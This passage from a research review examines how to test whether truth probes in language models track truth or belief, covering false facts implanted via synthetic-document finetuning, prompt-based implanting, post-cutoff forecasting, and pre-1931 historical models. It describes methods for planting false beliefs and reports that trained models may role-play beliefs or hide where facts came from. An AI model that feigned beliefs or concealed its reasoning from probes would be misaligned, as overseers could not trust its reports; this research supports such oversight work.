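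### Facts implanted with synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning changes what a model seems to believe as well as what it says. The experimenter has another model write a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true. That model then uses the description to generate thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, written as if the claim were true. The experimenter then finetunes the model under test on these documents.

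Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method on Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact they trained a separate copy of the model on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They chose 24 facts from four classes of plausibility:

- Nine are egregious, meaning that they contradict basic knowledge. One has gravity weakening with the cube of distance, and another has professional bakers baking cakes at 450°F, where 350°F is usual.
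- Five are subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Five concern events before the model's training cutoff. In one, Kansas voters approve a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections, which they really rejected.
- Five concern events after the cutoff, about which the model has read nothing.

For the last class, Slocum and colleagues say they picked surprising real events and implanted versions in which the events did not happen. But their published list describes the June 2025 attack on Minnesota lawmakers as it really happened, so it is unclear what the model learned in that case.

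The implanted claims affected much more than direct answers. A model trained on the cake claim would write the wrong temperature into code for a smart oven. Most claims also persisted when the model was told to reason from first principles and after four rounds of argument with another model. The egregiously false claims were less stable. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

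Slocum and colleagues then trained an ordinary truth probe, a logistic regression on the final-token activations at layer 35, using 200 true and false statements about which category a person, company or plant belongs to. They applied it to multiple-choice questions with two options, one matching the implanted claim and one matching the real fact. The probe mostly scored the implanted claims as true and the facts they had displaced as false, except for the most egregious claims.

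Did the probe pass or fail? It tracked what the model had come to believe and failed to track the world. If it ranked every implanted claim above every displaced fact, its AUROC would be 1 against an answer key of the model's beliefs and 0 against a key of real facts. The two earlier designs never force this choice:

| Design | Example | In the experimenter's facts | In the model's belief | In the model's answer |
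|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented corpus | "Dana plumber" | False | False | Not tested |
| Quirky model, Bob's prompt | "12 + 34 = 56" | False | Probably false | True |
| Synthetic documents | "Bake cakes at 450°F" | False | True, if the training worked | True |

Slocum and colleagues score whether a model believes the claims implanted in it. They count a reversed probe verdict as evidence that the implanting succeeded, alongside the model's behaviour in related tasks and under challenge. This assumes that the probe measures belief, which the probe result alone cannot show. Agreement with the behavioural tests can show it, setting aside general doubts about whether a model's beliefs can be labelled at all. For claims implanted with synthetic documents, the probe and the behavioural tests broadly agree, with both indicating deep belief in most claims and shallow belief in the egregious ones.

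The probe's scores and the models' behavior agree less well when the false claim is in the prompt. Slocum and colleagues also had Claude write persuasive instructions asserting each claim, and placed the best ones at the start of the conversation. The probe again scored most of the claims as true and the real facts as false, but these models often gave the claims up when challenged, so a high score doesn't show that a belief is stable. The probe may have been responding to what the conversation had established so far, as in the opposite-day experiment of Lampinen and colleagues.

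A lie detector should track belief, since a model that sincerely repeats an implanted falsehood isn't lying. But people who want answers to unresolvable questions need to know what is true, so this result should concern them. An implanted claim resembles a mistaken consensus because thousands of documents from apparently different sources all assert it. If a model's training text is uniformly wrong about something, a probe that tracks belief perfectly will label the error as true. Such a probe can still be useful where the model has combined evidence better than people have, but it can't be more accurate than the model's beliefs.

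### A stricter search for the displaced truth

A probe fitted to general knowledge might miss a subtler difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge, so Slocum and colleagues included implanted facts in the training data for their next probes. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in one copy of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a linear probe on the other 59, labelled by real-world truth, and tested it on the one left out. The probe tested on the Kansas claim, for example, had been trained on the 19 other implanted falsehoods, all labelled as false.

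The true implanted facts are an important control because, without them, a probe could separate true from false by detecting whether the model had learned a claim from synthetic documents. Including them makes that shortcut give wrong answers on a third of the topics.

These probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all of the false facts dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it. When Slocum and colleagues left out the true implanted facts, and so allowed the shortcut, the probes did better on events before the cutoff but still classified the facts dated after it as genuine knowledge.

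The after-cutoff facts were the hardest to catch, perhaps because the model had no record of the truth for a probe to find. Its training data contained nothing that contradicted them. However, each class had only five facts. Missing three of them is compatible with a true miss rate from about 23 to 88 percent, and missing all five is compatible with any rate above about 57 percent.

Slocum and colleagues go further than their test supports when they describe the missed facts as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge. A miss shows that a direction learned from 59 other topics does not transfer to the topic being tested. Another direction might still separate the tested claim from the truth, but nobody could find it without already knowing the answer.

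The successes are also hard to interpret. Slocum and colleagues investigated what such a probe detects by comparing a similar one with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, some with a recognizable meaning. As expected, the probe gave negative weight to features for false statements and conspiracy theories. It also gave negative weight to a feature for hypothetical scenarios, such as hitting a baseball thrown at 90 percent of the speed of light, and positive weight to features for things that are normal or conventional. The synthetic documents use words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe relied on this difference. They write that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief". A probe that flags an implanted falsehood because the documents called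 it astonishing would be scored as correct without having detected any memory of the truth.

### Implanting facts by prompt

Training a new copy of the model for each fact is expensive, which is one reason the experiments use so few. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to get the same effect from one round of training. They trained models, mainly Qwen3-8B, on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact inside a special tag. An experimenter can then put a fact that wasn't in the training data into the tag, and the model should treat it as if it had been learned in training.

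The main measure is the belief rate, the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions about unseen facts, it was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The trained model also invented supporting details, much as models trained on documents about a single fact do, but it abandoned claims under pressure more easily than those models did. After two rebuttals, it still held to the claim in 47 percent of conversations, compared with 0.6 percent for the original model. Facts dated after the cutoff, the class that best evaded the leave-one-out probes, are hard to implant this way because the model tended to say that it got them from the prompt.

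To look for disbelief inside the model, Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, which approximately translates a middle layer's activations into the words they make more likely. They counted how many of the top ten words were terms like "false" or "incorrect". Just after the original model had read a fact in the tag, the average count was 0.53 if the fact was false and 0.007 if it was true. In the trained model, the averages were 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones.

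The near-zero counts could mean that the model accepts the claims or that training weakened the signal. A control experiment suggests that training did weaken it, at least partly. When Sutradhar and Roger put plainly false statements in the instructions without the tag, the count was 1.74 in the original model and about 0.3 in the trained ones. The count also failed to predict which facts the model would defend under pressure, with an AUROC of 0.47. The AUROC was 0.79 after a further round of training that rewarded the model for acting on the fact and never mentioning the tag. But that training directly targeted the belief rate, and the model may have learned to hide where the fact came from.

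Like the document method, this design scores belief, but the label is less secure because the model could just be going along with the prompt. For facts about the model's own situation, Sutradhar and Roger measured only behaviour and do not claim belief. The design is attractive for testing probes because it puts thousands of facts in one model. An experimenter could first discard the facts that the model fails to defend, then estimate miss rates far more precisely than with five facts per class.

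### Signs that a fact is synthetic

An implanted fact is a good proxy only if the model stores it the way it stores other facts. Models can often detect that the documents used to implant it are artificial. When Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama 3.3 70B to rate their documents, it judged those on most topics very likely to be machine-written. A revision step meant to remove obvious giveaways, such as "[Name Here]" placeholders, made the documents look even more synthetic to Claude 4 Sonnet.

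Helping the model recognize synthetic documents did surprisingly little to stop it from believing them. Some documents opened with a notice that they were synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The notice weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. Training the model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about the method made no difference either. The experimenters succeeded when they told the model, in training conversations, that a set of facts was false and that it had to pretend otherwise. Once they removed this instruction, the model no longer asserted the claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to play a role without changing its own beliefs. Future models might do the same without an instruction, and experimenters would then be wrong about what the models believe.

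The training also leaves traces in the finished model. Asking it whether it had surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted fact. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found similar traces in the activations, even on unrelated text. The study compared models before and after training, averaging the change in activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts. For a model trained on the false baking facts, translating the average change into words gave "Culinary" and "masterful". When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cake baking if the average change was added to its activations.

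Implanting a false fact can also make a model more likely to judge other invented things real. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as the mineral "orrenite", were real or fictional. The original Qwen3-8B gave "real" an average probability of 0.8 percent. In models trained on documents about one false fact, the average rose to 34 percent, although most of the invented things were unrelated to those documents. The prompt-based method raised it to 12 percent. Probe results from a model with implanted false facts may not carry over to one without them.

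The main danger in probe testing is that a probe detects the traces left by implanting a fact instead of the fact's falsehood. It would then do well on implanted facts but fail on unresolvable questions, which carry no such traces. Implanting true facts by the same procedure helps, and so does keeping expressions of surprise out of the documents. The study of activation differences found that mixing in unrelated text removed most of the traces, though in some cases the model then learned the intended facts less well. Slocum and colleagues used such a mixture for the 70B models but left it out of the 8B model to save computation, so the leave-one-out probes may have had more traces to detect. But that model's training covered 40 different topics, which may itself have weakened the traces.

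## Questions settled after the training cutoff

Implanting facts changes the model that the experimenter wants to study and can leave traces. The experimenter can avoid both problems by leaving the model unchanged and using questions settled after its training cutoff. If a model's training text ends in December 2025, it cannot contain the unemployment figures for June 2026, so a probe that correctly classifies claims about those figures is not relying on a memorized answer. The experimenter can freeze the probe and wait for the figures, or pick claims whose answers came out between the model's cutoff and the experiment.

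The meaning of a good score depends on why the answer was missing from the training text. The winner of next year's election may not be determined yet, so there may be nothing for the model to represent except the odds. By contrast, an open mathematical conjecture was already true or false when training ended, but nobody had a proof either way. Researchers can also train a model only on old text, such as books and newspapers from before 1931. They can then test it on later events and look up thousands of answers without waiting.

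### Future events have a ceiling

Suppose half the events in a test have a 70 percent chance of happening and the other half have a 30 percent chance. A perfect forecaster knows which events are in which half, and nobody can know more than that in advance. If the forecaster predicts that the likely events will happen and the unlikely ones will not, it will be right 70 percent of the time.

The AUROC has the same limit. Of the events that do happen, 70 percent come from the likely half, and of those that do not, 30 percent do. A random event that happened therefore outranks a random event that did not with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The two tie with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and ties count half, so

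AUROC = 0.49 + 0.42/2 = 0.70

With chances of 90 and 10 percent, the ceiling rises to 0.90. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the ceiling is 75 percent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.83. The experimenter rarely knows the true chances, so they can't tell whether a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 is mediocre or has reached the ceiling.

A feature that encodes informed opinion does just as well. If well-informed people put each event's chance at either 70 or 30 percent, a probe that reads their opinion also reaches 70 percent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.70. Separately scoring the questions where opinion was wrong works when the answers are fixed, but it does not help here, because the events that surprise good forecasters are unlikely ones that happened and likely ones that did not. Even a perfect forecaster gets all of these wrong, so a probe that did well on them would have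 been lucky or had access to a leak.

Truth and opinion can still differ if people misjudge the odds. If the crowd gives some events a 60 percent chance and others 40 percent when the true chances are 70 and 30 percent, it ranks the events exactly as a perfect forecaster would, so accuracy and AUROC cannot distinguish the two. The Brier score can, because it measures the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25. The perfect forecaster averages 0.21 and the crowd 0.22. Detecting so small a difference with 80 percent probability takes about 660 events and a probe whose output is a meaningful probability, which a CCS score is not.

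Some forecasting benchmarks use opinion as the standard. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, collected 2,256 questions from Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast events, and derived a reference confidence for each from the community's last forecast. They distinguish physical probabilities from human beliefs, and chose beliefs because physical probabilities are usually unavailable. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four models about 1,350 events that had not yet happened, and measured how far each forecast was from the price on Polymarket, a betting market. Using opinion is a sensible way to get quick results about forecasting, but a test of truth probes has to use the outcomes as its hidden answers. Otherwise, in the example above, a probe that copied the crowd would get a perfect score, while one that gave the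 real odds would lose points wherever they differed from the crowd's.

### Telling a model to forget

Waiting for outcomes is slow, and the most capable models tend to have the latest cutoffs, so there are few settled questions to test them on. One shortcut is to ask about older events and tell the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested the shortcut on nine models with about 470 yes-no questions from Metaculus. Some questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the others after the latest. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the two groups would have been about equally hard for the models, but it closed only 48 percent of the gap in Brier score. It closed 91 percent for business questions but 33 percent for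 politics and geopolitics, perhaps because wars and elections get much more coverage.

Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one, using only predictions from each question's first two weeks, so the later questions were not simply harder. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text covered the last quarter of 2024, scored 0.136 on events from that period. GPT-5.1, whose training text ended in September 2024, scored 0.204 on the same questions, although the two models were about equally good at forecasting events not covered by either model's training text.

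The problem rarely showed in the models' written reasoning. With the instruction in place, at least 98 percent of the reasoning texts did not refer to later events. In one text, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100 percent probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited the ratifications that made it possible.

Instructing the model to forget the outcome should work even less well for probes, because the instruction changes what the model writes but can leave the remembered outcome in its activations. A truth probe that worked as intended would still detect that outcome, and the experimenter would mistake the model's memory for a prediction.

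*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) found no sign of such an advantage. It tested six Claude and Qwen models on 3,000 Polymarket questions, without news articles or other help. The four Claude models did slightly better on events from after June 2025 than on events from before 2025, which they should have been able to remember from training. But three of the four have listed cutoffs later than June 2025, so they may have read about some of the later events too. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.1, has an estimated cutoff of March 2025. Its Brier score improved from 0.211 on the earlier events to 0.183 on the later ones. The two Qwen models improved by similar amounts, 0.021 and 0.030, even though both groups of events came after their cutoff. The later questions were therefore probably easier, and Opus 4.1 seems to have gained little from having read about the earlier period.

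The two results are compatible if models recall famous events better than obscure ones. Betting markets cover many minor matters, such as the weather and cryptocurrency prices. Li, Li and Cong also found that heavily traded questions were relatively easy before the cutoff and relatively hard after it. Choosing obscure events reduces the leakage, but using questions settled after the training cutoff is safer.

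On the later questions, the Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, only slightly better than the 0.216 scored by always forecasting the overall share of "yes" outcomes. Even good models extracted only a little information from these questions, so a probe on their activations might find little.

### Probes on forecasting questions

A brief search found no study that fitted a truth probe to checkable facts and then scored it on events after the model's cutoff. The closest work addresses a different question. The search did not cover probes on open mathematical problems.

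*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari et al., 2026) studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to forecast. The model reads a question, usually with five news articles, reasons in writing, and then gives an answer and a confidence level. A probe uses the model's activations during this process to predict whether the answer will prove correct. The probe had an AUROC of 0.756 and the model's stated confidence had 0.758, so the probe was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

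The probe gave more realistic probabilities than the model's stated confidence. Answers that the model gave with 93 percent confidence were right only 70 percent of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.093 for the stated figures and 0.044 for the probe. In two other models, the probes ranked answers better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.768 against 0.669 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.783 against 0.691 for GLM-4.5-Air. Some of the reasoning texts revealed the answer or the confidence level before the end. Without those texts, the advantage remained clear only for GLM-4.5-Air.

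Sarfati and colleagues trained these probes on thousands of forecasting questions with known outcomes, using whether the model's own answer was right as the label. This makes them correctness probes rather than truth probes, and they can succeed by recognizing easy questions, such as those where an article mentions the answer. Eternis-Forecaster was right on 86 to 94 percent of such questions and on 26 to 33 percent of the others. Its overall accuracy was about 37 percent, which implies that roughly one question in nine had such an article. A detector that only identified these questions would have an AUROC of about 0.63.

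A stricter test would train the probe on plain facts, remove the articles, and score each possible outcome as a statement. It would use only events from after the model's cutoff and compare the probe with the crowd's forecast on the same day. The ceiling would still apply, so a tie with the crowd would not show whether the probe measures the actual odds or people's opinion of them.

### An assumption that experts got wrong

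Mathematics avoids the ceiling because a true mathematical statement was already true before anyone proved it. It can also provide statements that experts were wrong about when the model was trained.

Two hypotheses in theoretical computer science were settled in October 2026. The first concerns the 3SUM problem, which is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to n² for a list of n numbers. The second concerns the all-pairs shortest paths problem, which is to find the shortest route between every two points of a network. The standard algorithms take about n³ steps for n points. Decades of work had reduced the number of steps, but not enough to lower the exponents 2 and 3. Computer scientists hypothesized that nobody could lower them, and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too.

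*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with algorithms that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the method, the two authors simplified and strengthened it, and Claude verified the main results with the proof checker Lean. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2 percent smaller than n², so no experiment on real computers would have revealed that the 3SUM hypothesis was false.

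Both problems reduce to a question about triangles in networks, so a fast algorithm for that question gives fast algorithms for both. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that many researchers had come to see the triangle question as one of the most reliably hard in the field, "and the evidence seemed good". A test could give the statement "Some algorithm solves 3SUM in n^c steps, for a constant c below 2" to a model whose training text ends before October 2026. A probe should score the statement as true if it follows truth and as false if it follows expert consensus.

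If the probe scores the statement as false, however, the experimenter learns little, because the model had read the same literature as the experts and probably shared their assumption. Claude's discovery shows that a model can find an answer that contradicts the consensus, but not that a model does so while reading a single sentence. The experimenter could let the model work on the problem first and record the activations before it gives a verdict. But if the model has found an algorithm, it can write the algorithm down and people can check it without a probe. The probe would be most useful when the model has a correct hunch that it cannot yet prove.

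A single statement is also far too few, since a probe that guesses has an even chance of passing. The October paper refuted several related hypotheses, but it used one method for all of them, so they count as little more than one test item. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different algorithm for 3SUM in November and extended the approach to sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of terms. This adds hardly any independent statements. A proper test needs unrelated problems from different fields, including some where the experts turned out to be right. Otherwise, a probe that simply contradicts the experts would get a perfect score.

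One clear advantage of this test item is that very similar questions remain open. The strong exponential time hypothesis holds that, for logical formulas built from yes-no variables, no algorithm can in general do substantially better than trying every combination of values. Researchers have used it in the same way as the other two hypotheses, and the new method does not affect it. If a probe had passed tests on many settled assumptions of this type, applying it to this open one would be a smaller extrapolation than going from the capitals of countries to the morality of abortion.

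### Models that have read only old text

Researchers can use many more expert errors if the model was trained only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They chose the date because American copyright on such works has expired. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on text from the web. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model with a 1913 cutoff. They trained it on 54 billion tokens, nearly all from books in Harvard's libraries.

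Continental drift shows how a probe test on talkie could work. Most geologists rejected the idea in 1930, but geologists now accept that the continents have moved. The experimenter would first train a probe on statements that were uncontroversial in 1930 and remain so, such as sums and the locations of cities, then freeze the probe and apply it to "Africa and South America were once joined". The probe should score this statement as false if it follows the consensus in talkie's training text, and as true if it follows truth.

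Old errors are much more useful with talkie than with ordinary models. Unless present-day opinions have leaked into talkie's training text, a correct score cannot come from a feature that tracks what experts now think. It could still come from a feature that tracks the arguments of the minority who favoured continental drift in 1930, so the experimenter should include minority views that turned out to be wrong.

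A probe trained on the modern twin with the same statements should score continental drift as true, whether it tracks truth or consensus. If it does, and talkie's probe scores drift as false, the scores most likely depend on the claims in each model's training text. If both probes score drift as false, they may just be inaccurate on geology.

One statement is again too few. If the experimenter collects 30 unrelated claims on which the experts of 1930 were wrong, a probe that tracks their consensus would get nearly all of them wrong. A probe that guesses at random would get about 15 right, and would reach 20 or more only 5 percent of the time. A score of 15 could therefore look like progress beyond the consensus when the probe is only noisy. The test also needs at least 30 claims on which the experts of 1930 were right, because a noisy probe would do badly on those too.

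The statements must also use ideas that the model can understand. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a classical Chinese language model that gave fluent but completely wrong explanations of Bitcoin in terms of ancient ritual jade. A probe on talkie would return a score for "Tectonic plates float on the mantle", but the score might be unrelated to tectonic plates. "Africa and South America were once joined" is safer, since any reader in 1930 would have understood it.

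The search found no truth-probe study of talkie or any other historical model.

### Leaks into the old text

The test is valid only if the training text really predates the cutoff. In an example published by Levine and colleagues, talkie's output names Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936, gives 1933 as the start of his term, and lists laws from his New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version also contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the text for anachronisms, but misdated modern documents and modern introductions to old books can get past such filters.

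Luo and colleagues measured leakage in several historical models by computing how improbable descriptions of 2,344 events were under each model. The events came from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. For the historical models, the descriptions became less predictable around the cutoff and stayed that way. This suggests that the models' training data contained little about later events, but a few leaks could go unnoticed in an average over many events.

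They therefore also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. An answer met the strict standard if it gave the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question, and the relaxed standard if it gave just a correct detail.

| Model | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
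| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The low recall rates for later events may partly reflect poor recall in general, since the models also fail to recall most of the earlier events, which their training text should cover. Dividing the later rate by the earlier one crudely corrects for this. By the relaxed standard, talkie recalled later events 1.7 percent as often as earlier ones, and TypewriterLM 3 percent as often. Leakage could be smaller than these ratios suggest, because some of the answers may be lucky guesses, but it could also be larger for topics that Wikipedia's timelines leave out.

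Even a rare leak matters if it concerns the statement under test. Luo and colleagues traced an answer about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 to a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. The library catalogue dated the series by its first year, so later volumes passed the filter. An earlier version of TypewriterLM contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. A long-running geological journal could leak the later evidence for continental drift in the same way. The experimenter should search the training text for each topic in the test and ask the model about later discoveries in the same field.

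Training a historical model to hold conversations can also expose it to knowledge from after its cutoff. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to produce practice conversations. Luo and colleagues instead took the answers from old documents and allowed almost no words from outside the source passage. A probe doesn't need a model that can chat, so experimenters can avoid the problem by using the model as it was before conversational training.

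(Ordinary models have a milder form of the same problem, since, as Luo and colleagues point out, a model's published cutoff can differ from its effective one.)

### Weak models and bad scans

Historical models are also weak, partly because all their training text comes from scanned paper, and the software that converts scans into text makes many mistakes on old pages. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that training on such text was only 30 percent as efficient as training on the same works transcribed by people. Simple automatic corrections raised the figure to about 70 percent. Newer AI systems read the pages more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which would contaminate the training text.

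Luo and colleagues found that talkie scored 35.6 percent and TypewriterLM 27.9 percent on the harder part of a multiple-choice school science test. Most questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25 percent. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with less than a third of talkie's parameters, scored 51.6 percent. Some of the difference comes from modern wording and topics, but talkie also scores lower than its twin on questions that would have made sense in 1930.

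The models do better on questions about their own period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. Among the models tested by comparing the probabilities they assigned to good and bad answers, talkie came first. It chose the right answer to 44 percent of the questions on knowledge and inference, against 34 percent for a version trained on web text. It was clearly worse than commercial models at writing its own answers. This weakness may matter less for a probe, which does not depend on the model's writing. But the benchmark gives credit for answers that fit the period, and a model that fits 1930 closely may well have learned the errors of that time.

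A probe could therefore fail on talkie because such a model never infers more than its sources state. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, truth directions carried over to new topics better in larger models. A failure on talkie would be weak evidence about models that can discover new mathematics. A success would be more informative if the experimenter could rule out leaks.

Training a series of models with different cutoffs would make leaks easier to spot. *SciTBERT* (2026) is a family of scientific text models, one for each year from 2013 to 2025. If a question was settled in 2019, a probe's output on the 2018 model should not depend on the answer, and a comparison with the 2020 model would show the effect of training on the answer. Each model splits text into tokens differently, so their activations are not comparable and the experimenter would have to train a new probe for each model.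 The models are also built to represent text rather than converse, so it is harder to check what they have learned by asking them questions.

### Backtests in astronomy

Recent science could supply examples of expert errors that a modern model can understand. Mao (2026), in *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery*, ran a historical backtest of a system that generates research questions. The system read 2,512 papers from before 2021 on the atmospheres of planets around other stars, looked for tensions between published claims, and produced ten questions. Mao then compared these with 1,891 papers from 2021 to 2026. Later research had answered two of the questions, made progress on seven, and posed the remaining one without resolving it.

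One of the answered questions concerned the planet HD 209458 b, whose atmosphere seemed to contain much less water than expected for a planet of a Sun-like star. The system's question was whether the shortage was real or a product of the analysis. In 2025, new analyses found a normal amount of water. The earlier claim suits a probe test because it was published before 2021 and later proved wrong, though it was not necessarily the consensus. A current model may have been trained on the correction, so the test would require a model with an older cutoff.

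Such cases are rare. In a larger backtest, *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) found that later work refuted the premise of 3.2 percent of questions based on highly cited results. At that rate, an experimenter would need about 940 questions to collect 30 refuted premises. Looking for tensions in the evidence raised the rate to 13 percent, which would reduce the number needed to about 230. Asking a language model directly for research questions yielded no refuted premises in a sample of 125.

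The labels are a more serious problem, because two people who independently judged 90 items agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The most capable AI judges agreed with each other much more (a kappa of 0.60), but they agreed with the human experts about as little as the humans agreed with each other. Mao blames the categories, which require judgements such as whether a paper "partially" addresses a question. A probe test could use narrower claims, such as whether a planet's water content is above a stated amount, but someone would still have to decide when the later literature has settled the matter.

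Mao's backtests evaluate the questions that a system generates, but a probe test could copy one of their steps. On 17 August 2026, Mao froze 200 new questions, to be scored against papers published between 2027 and 2030. Researchers could write down claims that are still disputed, so that no model available today could have read the answers. They could then record a frozen probe's score and the prevailing expert opinion for each claim, and publish the list now.

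## Hard questions with answers checked by experts

Historical models are weak in specialist science, and recent events provide few settled questions for testing the newest models. An experimenter can test a capable model today on questions that specialists have answered but most people could not. The experimenter trains the probe on statements anyone can check, such as the locations of cities, then freezes it and scores it on a subject such as graduate physics, using the specialists' answers as the hidden answers.

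Most people would have to guess at graduate physics, so this design can separate truth from lay opinion, but not from the opinion of the experts who wrote the answer key.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much is lost by training only on easy questions. They compared a model's scores on the same hard questions without training, after training on easy questions, and after training on hard ones. As in the quirky-model experiments, the result is the share of a gap recovered, here the gap between no training and training on hard questions. If the three scores are 50, 58 and 60 percent, easy training recovers 80 percent of the gap.

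The questions ranged from primary-school science to college physics and computer science, and most of the experiments used Llama-2 70B. One training method fitted a linear probe to 160 questions. The probe scored each answer option from the activations at the last token, and the option with the highest score was taken as the answer. Across several methods and definitions of difficulty, training on easy questions usually recovered 70 to 100 percent of the gain. The share fell as the gap in difficulty grew. On college science questions, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74 percent, and training on third-grade examples recovered 57 percent.

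Training a probe on easy questions can even work better than training it on hard ones, because people make fewer mistakes when labeling them. Hase and colleagues added random errors to the training labels, at twice the rate for hard questions as for easy ones. Once 10 percent of the easy labels and 20 percent of the hard labels were wrong, the probe trained on easy questions did better on the hard test. They caution that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions, for which almost no amount of effort produces reliable labels.

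Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a less favourable conclusion by defining difficulty differently. They took the published results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions and fitted a formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

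A model has an even chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and an 88 percent chance when its ability is 2 higher. Researchers sorted each set of questions into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels, and at distant levels it sometimes made the model perform worse than it had without training.

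These experiments changed all the model's weights, which can damage its existing abilities. Fitting a probe doesn't change the model, so the results may understate how well probes would do. But Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, mostly had little correlation with difficulty for models. Even a question that most people can't check may be simple recall for a model trained on the textbooks, so a probe's success on such questions doesn't show that it would work on questions that are hard for the model too.

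Direct tests of truth probes have had mixed results. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple factual statements and applied them to Llama-3.1-8B's activations on MMLU, a set of school, college and professional exam questions. These probes generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. On trivia questions, 55 percent of the answers sampled from the model were correct. Among the answers one probe accepted, 64 percent were correct, which implies that about 20 percent of those it rejected were correct. Bao and colleagues warn that their probes probably capture the overlap between truth and widely accepted belief.

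A result from October 2026 fits that warning. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-in-means direction from right and wrong answers to 50 school science questions. They used it to choose answers in three small models, and compared its accuracy with that of choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. On biology, chemistry and world history questions from MMLU, the direction was more accurate in eight of nine cases, by up to 22 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, it gained only 5 to 13 points, while a direction computed from TruthfulQA's own questions gained 38 to 45.

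The direction from school science therefore helped much less than it could have on questions where popular belief is often wrong, as we would expect if it partly tracked popular belief. However, Armstrong and colleagues describe the TruthfulQA direction as separating well-calibrated answers from overconfident ones. Some of the TruthfulQA direction's advantage may come from cautious wording. If so, the school science direction missed less truth than the comparison suggests.

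### Statements that take several steps to check

Questions can also be hard because they require computation. Poulis and colleagues varied the amount of computation while holding the required knowledge nearly constant. They built nine tasks, six about the locations of cities and three about arithmetic. In the simplest city task, each statement gives one fact. Other city tasks add a negation, join two facts, or require counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". The arithmetic statements contain one, two or three operations.

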